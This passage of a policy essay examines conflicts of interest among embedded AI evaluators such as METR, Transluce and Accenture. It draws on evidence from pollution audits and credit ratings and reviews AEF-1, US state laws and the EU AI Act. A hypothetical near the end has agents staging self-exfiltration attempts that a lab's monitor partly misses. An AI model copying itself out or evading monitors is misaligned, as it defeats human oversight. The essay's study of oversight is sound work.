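METR now bans gifts from frontier-lab employees, which it previously only limited. The ban also covers donations made at an employee's direction, so employees cannot give through a charitable fund they control.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from labs and their employees, including payment for evaluations, but requires it to publish the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the labs themselves, and as of November 2026 it had not done a paid evaluation.

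Anthropic staff gave 32% of Transluce's income, which is a lot from the employees of one company. Many of these donors presumably own Anthropic shares, so a damning report on the company could make them poorer. Transluce refuses funding that gives the donor editorial control, but a manager planning next year's budget might avoid upsetting these donors without being asked. The risk is greater if one donor gave most of the money, because that donor could badly damage Transluce by stopping, whereas a hundred small donors would find it hard to act together. Transluce publishes the percentages but not the number of donors.

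The money could also make Transluce too hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. To address this risk, when Transluce publishes findings about a model, it discloses funding from the model's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, and employees of either. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a lab, including one held through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that lab's systems.

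Both groups' rules miss former lab employees. Transluce counts a donor as a lab employee only if the donor worked at a lab when giving the money, so the 32% would not include a gift from someone who left Anthropic last year with a fortune in shares. METR's ban covers current employees but not former employees or investors.

The gap for investors matters more for METR. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as another investor. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that later invested in Anthropic.

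METR takes no money from lab employees but does take some that traces back to people who own part of a lab. It also has many donors with no obvious stake, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so outsiders can't work out how much of the total comes from investors. Banning all donors with a stake would be impractical, because almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google. But METR could publish the share of its income that comes from large investors in the labs it assesses, as Transluce does for money from lab employees.

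### Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

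Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the same announcement conceded the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that Anthropic was paying because neither source existed yet.

This is a fair excuse for the lack of government money but a weaker one for the lack of a pool, because a single lab could start one. Anthropic could have given the money to an outside trustee and let the trustee choose and pay the evaluator.

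Besides the fee, Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, which the two companies announced in December 2025. It included a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The companies planned to sell AI services together, at first to heavily regulated customers such as banks and hospitals. Dario Amodei described Accenture developers' use of the programming tool Claude Code as Anthropic's largest deployment ever. Accenture therefore makes money by persuading cautious businesses that they can rely on Claude. If its evaluators found that Claude was dangerous, that would hurt Accenture's own sales as well as Anthropic's.

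Accenture takes in around $70 billion a year, but its size does not protect its evaluators from commercial pressure if the people who promote and pay them also sell Claude. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the Enron account depended on it heavily, and they were the ones who dealt with Enron's accounting.

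Accenture does have some advantages over METR. It knows how ordinary businesses use AI, which METR has little reason to study, and it can hire far more people. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. That makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill, but it also means a business partner of OpenAI now has evaluators inside Anthropic.

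Paying outsiders to write a test is safer than paying them to judge a model, because other people can inspect the test and run it on every lab's models. This works only if the test becomes public. In 2024 Anthropic offered to fund other organisations to develop new tests because it thought the supply was limited, but The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted that Anthropic hadn't made clear how it would share the results with the industry.

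### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It has also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, argues that METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules on conflicts of interest. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict, and so might one whose boss had done so.

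Gyges also points to ties between funders and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy, which supported the Alignment Research Center when METR was still part of it. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several METR employees came from Coefficient Giving, including Ajeya Cotra, who used to direct grants there.

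Gyges's claim about a recent $10 million for METR is much more speculative. According to Gyges, the money came from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and probably went to RAND on the understanding that METR would get it. Gyges admits having no proof of this. METR and RAND had already worked together on a project funded by other donors, so RAND had an ordinary reason to support METR.

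Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR could easily afford this, and the review would address friendships, which donation rules don't cover. People who have been friends for ten years may believe each other's explanations too readily, even if neither has any money at stake.

Some closeness between testers and labs is hard to avoid, because few people know how to test these models and many of them learned at a lab. Beth Barnes came to the Alignment Research Center from OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, an economist on METR's technical staff, also left OpenAI. Wired reported in 2025 that he had complained that his OpenAI team was becoming an advocacy arm of the company. People who leave a lab unhappy may be harder on it than testers who never worked there.

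Moves from evaluators to labs are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to please it now. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that before credit analysts left rating agencies to join companies they had rated, they gave those companies higher ratings than other agencies did. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of the audit team becomes one of the company's top financial officers.

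METR offers base salaries that compete with those at the top labs, which reduces the temptation to leave for one, though it can't match the shares that labs give their staff. Evaluators could require staff to report any job talks with a lab and stop working on its models at once. They could also publish where departing staff go, so that outsiders could see whether favourable reports often came before job offers.

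### Bak-Coleman's criticism

On 28 November 2026 the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman combined these ties into a single argument. He was responding to an open letter about how embedded evaluators should work, in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, called for labs to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asked whether the Forum's own members met that condition.

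Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that worries a great deal about AI. Bak-Coleman argues that no evaluator can declare itself independent, because independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would think. He takes this standard from METR's own conflict policy, under which staff are supposed to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would then trust the assessment materially less.

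He then asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies, and with green-sounding names for the charities and evaluators. Few people would accept those evaluators as independent.

The claim about shared funders largely holds for METR, given its links to Tallinn and Schmidt, and Transluce's own figures support it even more clearly. The claim that charities set up the evaluators is too strong for METR. Open Philanthropy funded METR's parent organisation, but METR's first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED.

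Bak-Coleman's two examples of staff movement are weaker. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. This shows that evaluators are close to each other, which matters if one is supposed to check another's work, but it isn't a tie to a lab. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. But in 2025 Hedley helped organise an open letter urging two state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, which someone hoping to be invited back would be unlikely to do. Bak-Coleman also remarks that many members' websites look alike, but the members may just like the same designers.

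The comparison with oil and tobacco is also imperfect. Bak-Coleman links to the World Health Organization's warning about the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The tobacco company Philip Morris had promised that foundation about $80 million a year and paid it directly. The investors who donate to METR are a step further removed, and they are only some of its donors.

He expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former lab employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He could have made a stronger argument about the shares. A donor who puts Anthropic shares into a charity no longer profits personally, but the charity has more to give away when the share price rises, so an evaluator that relies on that charity would still gain.

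The evaluators' best reply is their record. Three weeks before Bak-Coleman's article, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. An organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do that. METR also publicly disclosed its own social ties.

METR's other main answer to conflicts is to reduce them where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure works less well than it sounds. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. METR's staff, unlike volunteers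 in a laboratory, have a reputation to protect, but the experiment is still a good reason to prefer removing a conflict to disclosing it.

Shared funders may also affect which questions evaluators ask. Donors who fear that people will lose control of AI pay for tests of that risk. An evaluator could run those tests honestly and still not test for discrimination, fraud or harm to children.

### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

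This evidence shows that evaluators have reasons to be lenient, but not that they are. Measuring bias directly would require comparing the findings of evaluators with ties to a lab to those of evaluators without them, on the same model and with the same access. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI danger tests.

Other fields have better evidence. Bak-Coleman cites a review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises clinical evidence, which found that studies sponsored by drug and device companies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. But this correlation could have innocent causes, such as companies mostly testing products that are likely to work. A large experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids that problem.

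Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid them directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

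The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules and randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, so they couldn't earn more by pleasing a factory. Soon after an auditor's visit, other technicians returned to a random fifth of the measurement sites to repeat the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The remaining factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

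Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories that hadn't chosen them. So the difference came mainly from the arrangement rather than the auditors' characters. This weakens the argument that an AI evaluator can be trusted because its staff are honest.

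The factories' average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories vary), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. These factories had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might have achieved little if factories could still choose them. Or the repeat measurements might have accounted for most of the effect, because an auditor who expects to be checked has a reason to be honest whoever pays.

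### Credit ratings

The auditors in Gujarat were mostly little-known firms, but even large, famous credit rating agencies with a lot to lose gave higher ratings when the companies they rated began to pay them.

A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. For decades the agencies earned their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. During those years, both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

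*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's also started charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds where the agency had most to gain, such as those likely to bring large fees.

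During the housing boom of the 2000s, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate complicated bundles of mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad models and a national fall in house prices explain part of this, but the agencies also knew that banks could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict.

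Competition didn't solve the problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. A rater that can lose customers to a rival has less to gain from being strict.

Anthropic has now made a similar comparison possible for AI. It lets both Accenture and METR work inside the company but pays only Accenture. If the two independently rated the same models on the same scale and published their ratings, outsiders could see over a few years whether Accenture was regularly more generous. The comparison would be rough, because the two also differ in skill and in what they worry about, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now.

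### What carries over to AI

METR's refusal of fees covers only one of the changes in Gujarat, as the table shows.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The factory | A lottery | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody routinely | Other technicians, at a fifth of sites | Nobody with the same access | No settled practice |
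| What counts as passing | A legal limit | A legal limit | Anthropic's own thresholds | No agreed standard |

The lottery would be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, and it didn't matter much which one a factory got. Few organisations can assess whether a model might escape human control. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and those working inside Anthropic can't work inside OpenAI at the same time. A lottery is pointless with only one candidate, and with one good candidate and three weak ones it might be worse than letting the lab choose.

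Repeat measurements would be much easier. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tasks, or grade a random fifth of its transcripts without seeing the original grades. This would take a few days' work and some computing. The second evaluator wouldn't need to be as capable as METR, because checking whether a model cheated on a particular task is easier than designing the evaluation.

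In Gujarat, a technician could take a second reading in the chimney and compare it with the legal limit. But much of what AI evaluators now publish is judgment rather than measurement, and Cotra's complaint about vague claims and immature measurements applies here too. When METR agrees that a risk is "very low", no one can use an instrument to check whether it should have written "low". A lenient evaluator is therefore harder to catch in AI than in Gujarat, and an honest one can't easily prove its honesty.

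The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI testing. Factories cleaned up because a regulator with real powers was going to read the reports. Donations, a lottery and repeat tests might all make an evaluator more accurate, but a lab could still release a model the evaluator found dangerous.

### How to get a friendly evaluator for nothing

A lab that wants a reassuring report can look for an honest evaluator who already believes the risks are low, without bribing anyone. Borrowers can do the same with bond ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that published ratings can be too high even when every agency is honest, if the borrower can see several ratings and publish the best. The effect grows with the complexity of the bond, because agencies disagree more about complex bonds.

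An invented example shows how large the effect could be for AI. Suppose several evaluators estimate the chance that a model will cause some serious harm. Each is honest and right on average, but their estimates vary around the true value $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, following a bell curve. The lab asks $n$ of them in private and lets only the lowest estimate appear. On average, the public then sees

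$$\text{published estimate} = \mu - c_n\,\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is about 0.56 for two evaluators, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. If the true chance is 10% and $\sigma$ is 4 percentage points, the best of three estimates averages about 6.6%, and the best of five about 5.3%. The lab has nearly halved the apparent danger without paying anyone, and none of the evaluators has written anything false.

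A lab can also guess whose estimates will be low before it commissions any, because evaluators write essays, give interviews and argue online. If its guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the eventual estimates, it gets half the benefit of seeing the estimates first, and choosing whichever of three evaluators it expects to give the lowest estimate brings the published figure down to about 8.3%. There would be no suppressed report to find, because the lab would have commissioned only one.

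A shortage of evaluators and a shortage of standards therefore cause different problems. When there are few evaluators, a lab has little choice, but each evaluator is hard to replace and hard to check. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would add capacity, but unless they agree more closely on how to judge a risk, Anthropic would also have more room to pick a convenient one. Agreed methods would reduce $\sigma$, and if all the evaluators gave nearly the same answer, a lab would gain little by choosing between them.

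Evaluators also select themselves. Someone who thinks labs should stop building these models at once probably won't want to work inside one, and the lab probably won't invite them to. The people who remain tend to think development can go ahead with care. They may be right, but the lab benefits from their view without having to ask for it.

The wish to be invited back also puts pressure on evaluators, particularly METR, which wants access rather than fees. But a lab that wants credible evaluators can't drop every one that complains, and there is some public evidence that harsh findings don't end a relationship. After Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had it test Claude Sonnet 4.5 later the same year. METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports in March and May 2026, and by October it had a team working inside the company.

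But METR agreed in each of those reviews that the overall risk was low or very low. Nobody yet knows how a lab would treat an evaluator that repeatedly and publicly called its best model too dangerous to use. METR's managers must sometimes wonder about this, and it could influence even principled people. If a finding is borderline, and publishing it might lose METR the access it needs to spot a much worse danger next year, softening the wording can look like the responsible choice.

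A lab could remove most of this pressure by promising access for a fixed period, say three years, which it could end early only if the evaluator leaked secrets or broke the law. The lab then couldn't cut off access in the second year because of a bad report in the first. The pressure would return near the end of the term, when the evaluator wanted a renewal. Judges on some constitutional courts serve a single long term for this reason, but there are too few qualified evaluators to rule out renewals. It would be better to let someone other than the lab decide whether to renew.

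## Standards and laws on evaluator independence

A lab decides which evaluators get access, and for how long, unless a rule gives someone else that power. By December 2026, evaluators and labs had written several voluntary rules, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union had both a law and a code of practice. Any such scheme has to settle who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the lab must show, who may publish, and who can act on a bad finding.

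The voluntary rules are most useful on access and publication. None of them takes the choice of evaluator away from the lab.

### AEF-1

The most detailed voluntary standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so evaluators wrote this standard for themselves. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete, which METR used in its four-company assessment and again in its November report on Anthropic.

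To meet Section 2.2, the lab must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, and Section 2.4 requires them to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist also covers particular conflicts, such as owning shares in the lab or having evaluation staff who also work for the lab or its direct competitors.

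AEF-1 therefore rules out control by the lab but allows many lesser ties if the evaluator discloses them. The lab can still choose and pay the evaluator. Transluce wrote its own policy to meet section 2.3. Under that policy, a lab that uses a paid Transluce evaluation to satisfy a regulator or reassure the public must disclose the payment too. Other evaluators should copy this rule because it puts the disclosure in the lab's own document, where readers are more likely to see it.

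### What the checklist misses

After Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, but it did not reassure him. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator whose conflicts of interest would not be revealed by any specific question on the AEF-1 checklist. He used to work at a lab and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. A charity run by one of the lab's investors funds his evaluations, and during one of them he accepts a job at the lab.

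The employment question covers only current jobs. An evaluator who left the lab last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer "No". Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous four years.

Bak-Coleman found cases of people evaluating a company they had worked for. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI listed Hewitt as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's assessment of four companies, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't list his recent job at OpenAI.

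The most troubling case is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. It also disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, though the question didn't require it to. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning the talks. Disclosure didn't remove the conflict, and one person's judgment can matter a good deal on such a small team.

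Another gap is that Section 2.2 forbids control by the lab under evaluation but not by its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic had invested the year before, would be one of its embedded assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

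Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. An evaluator could easily close the first gap for large donors by asking them about their stakes. The second is much harder to close, because nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back and would give the same answer if asked. The checklist could instead include a question about whether the lab can end access early, and on what grounds.

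Section 2.4 partly answers these criticisms because it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, and a job offer from the lab is plainly one, whether or not the checklist mentions it. But this general duty leaves each evaluator to decide what counts as a conflict, and a checklist is supposed to reduce that freedom. The Forum could fix most of the employment problem by replacing "simultaneously" with "in the past four years, or in prospect".

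Bak-Coleman goes too far when he describes the evaluations themselves as clearly captured. His examples show that a captured evaluator could pass the checklist and that some real ties don't appear on it, but not that those ties changed any findings.

### The open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for much more than AEF-1's control clause. The Forum published this open letter on 18 September, after the heads of several labs called for embedded evaluators. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist.

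Under the letter's terms, a lab can't own or govern its evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. Accenture wouldn't qualify because it sells services built on Claude. METR would meet the conditions on ownership and payment. The letter doesn't forbid fixed fees, and it assumes that labs will choose their evaluators. To limit the resulting harm, it asks each lab to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.

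Under the letter's proposals, evaluators would get the same access that the lab gives its own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees. They could speak to the company's board without management filtering the message. They would also have protection from retaliation, such as lawsuits, for reasonable but unflattering work, and funding that continues after a harsh report.

The letter would allow a lab to remove material from a report before publication only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These exceptions are broad enough that Anthropic could probably defend many of its November redactions as protecting intellectual property. The letter also calls for a "time-limited" redaction process, which would stop a lab from delaying a report for months, but the removed passages could stay secret forever.

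The letter is vaguer about what a lab must prove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes more concretely that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report the results publicly. This would give evaluators grounds to fail a lab, but it depends on labs making claims precise enough to be falsified, which Ajeya Cotra thinks they mostly haven't done. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions, and the letter doesn't require labs to act on them.

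### What the labs have agreed to

A year before the letter, the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had described a much looser arrangement in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Under it, outsiders can confirm a lab's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the lab lacks, but they complement internal work rather than replace it. Developers bring them in at what the developers judge to be "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

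The report covers technique well. It explains that an outsider who reruns a lab's tests can find scoring errors or discover that a small change in a prompt alters the result. It sensibly recommends repeating tests whose results fall just short of a danger threshold, because a small error there could change the decision. It also acknowledges that the field has no technical standards for these tests, so assessors design them differently and readers struggle to compare the results. But the body's members are the companies under assessment. The report mostly describes what they already do or have considered, and it does not require them to use an outside assessor.

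The White House Accord on Super Intelligence went further. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

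The committee is the accord's best feature, because it makes a named group inside the company responsible for acting on an outsider's finding. Evaluators have often reported to safety staff who couldn't delay a release on their own. But directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and they usually know the lab's executives well.

The accord is also two pages long and creates no new legal requirements. It allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company can choose whichever is less demanding. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*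 (2026). Its oversight will depend partly on whether it can demand evaluators' reports.

The accord has had some effect. Anthropic cited it two weeks later when announcing METR's new access, though Dario Amodei had promised that access before the signing.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require AI developers to use outside evaluators. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by stating that none were. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators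 removed that requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53 doesn't define an independent evaluator either, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release. Its main strength is that it makes a lab's voluntary promises enforceable once the lab publishes them in its framework. If a lab promises to have outsiders test every major model and then skips one, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The threat of a penalty also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

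New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. Under the ban, an evaluator's adverse report could have been evidence that a release was illegal.

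The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Labs subject to the law will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting evaluators. But the requirement will be easy to meet and much less useful if the state interprets "independent" loosely enough to let an auditor also sell the lab's products, as Accenture does with Claude.

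These audits happen once a year, but labs release models far more often. If a lab releases a model every three months and the auditor arrives midway between two releases, the year's four models will have been out for about 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 10.5 months. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking a lab's lasting practices, such as security and monitoring, than to deciding whether a particular model is ready for release.

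### Europe's code and the law behind it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an outside test before release. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Signing is voluntary. Most leading American labs have signed the code's safety and security chapter, but Meta refused.

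A lab can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the lab searched early and properly but found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is understandable while so few groups can do the work, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule. A lab that wanted less scrutiny would therefore have little reason to help the field grow.

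Under the code, an evaluator shouldn't depend on the lab for money, operations or management, and the lab shouldn't control its conclusions. That leaves open how much dependence is acceptable, because a fee that makes up 2% of an evaluator's income creates much less dependence than one that makes up 60%. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on such questions and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

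The AI Act, which underlies the code, binds companies whether or not they sign the code. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, so someone other than the lab can choose the evaluator. The Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules specifying that this access includes a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. If the final rules keep those terms, the experts could demand roughly the access that METR gets at Anthropic by invitation.

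The European Commission can also act on evaluators' findings by requiring a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw the model from the European market. Companies that refuse face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026. A lab can still release a model without waiting for approval, and these powers don't stop it from using the model internally or selling it elsewhere.

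| | Must an outsider evaluate? | What does it say about independence? | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, but the lab must describe its use of outsiders | No definition | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No definition | No, after the amendments |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The audit must be independent | The audit is a yearly check, not a permit |
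| EU code and AI Act | Usually, for labs that sign the code | No dependence on the lab for money, operations or management | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### One bad finding under two systems

Suppose in March 2028 an evaluator working inside a lab tests the system that is supposed to catch misbehaving agents. The evaluator stages 100 attempts by an agent to copy itself to an outside server, and the system misses 30. The lab promised in its published framework to catch at least 95%, and it plans to release a new model in three weeks.

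Under the voluntary rules, the evaluator first tells the safety staff, who may object that the staged attempts were unrealistic. If the lab follows the accord, the evaluator's report also goes to the board committee. A conscientious committee would delay the release until the lab had improved the system and the evaluator had retested it, which would be a success for voluntary oversight. But the committee could also accept the staff's objection and let the release go ahead.

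On terms like those Anthropic agreed with METR, the evaluator could still publish its conclusion that the monitoring was inadequate, but the lab could remove the figure of 30 misses because it isn't public. The evaluator could say that its conclusion depended on removed evidence, but a journalist covering the story wouldn't have the most important number. The lab could let the evaluator's access lapse at the end of the year, and no official would have to act.

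Now suppose the lab has no embedded evaluator and does only what Illinois requires, and its annual auditor runs the same test. The timing of the audit then matters as much as the auditor's skill. If the audit falls in March, the lab learns of the problem before the release, but if it falls in November, the public has already been using the model for about seven months.

The lab can't respond by ending outside scrutiny, because the law will require another audit in 2029. It might look for a more lenient auditor, which the rules on independence would have to prevent. The auditor also needs a specific promise to check the lab against. The lab promised to catch 95% of attempts and caught 70%, so it clearly failed. If it had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor would have to argue about what was appropriate. Even a clear failure would affect a release only if an official was willing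 to act on it.

California's SB 53 could help in either case, because a lab that commits to catching 95% in its framework but catches only 70% may be violating that framework. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the shortfall. The law requires labs to report critical safety incidents, which can include a model deceiving its developer to get past monitoring, but not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The lab would therefore probably not have to report the evaluator's finding. An evaluator bound by a secrecy agreement might also hesitate to tell the state.

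In Europe, a signatory's report to the AI Office should include the outside evaluator's findings. An official who can restrict the model could then read the number not available to the public. This is a considerable advantage over the American arrangements, although nobody yet knows how readily the Commission would use its power to restrict a model against a major American company.

### Pooled and public money

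The simplest reform is for labs to pay into a common fund, with trustees who choose which evaluations to pay for. No evaluator would then lose its income by upsetting one lab. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would fund and accredit evaluators. The paper describes AI safety claims as relying "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. That is nearly right for unreleased models but overstates the problem for released ones, since METR tested DeepSeek's models without asking permission.

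Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes institutions modelled on Germany's TÜV organisations, which began by inspecting steam boilers. In the nineteenth century, boiler owners formed associations whose engineers inspected the members' boilers. The owners still paid, but no inspector depended on any one of them. The plan calls for setting up the AI institutions before the first disaster, whereas the boiler inspectors came after explosions.

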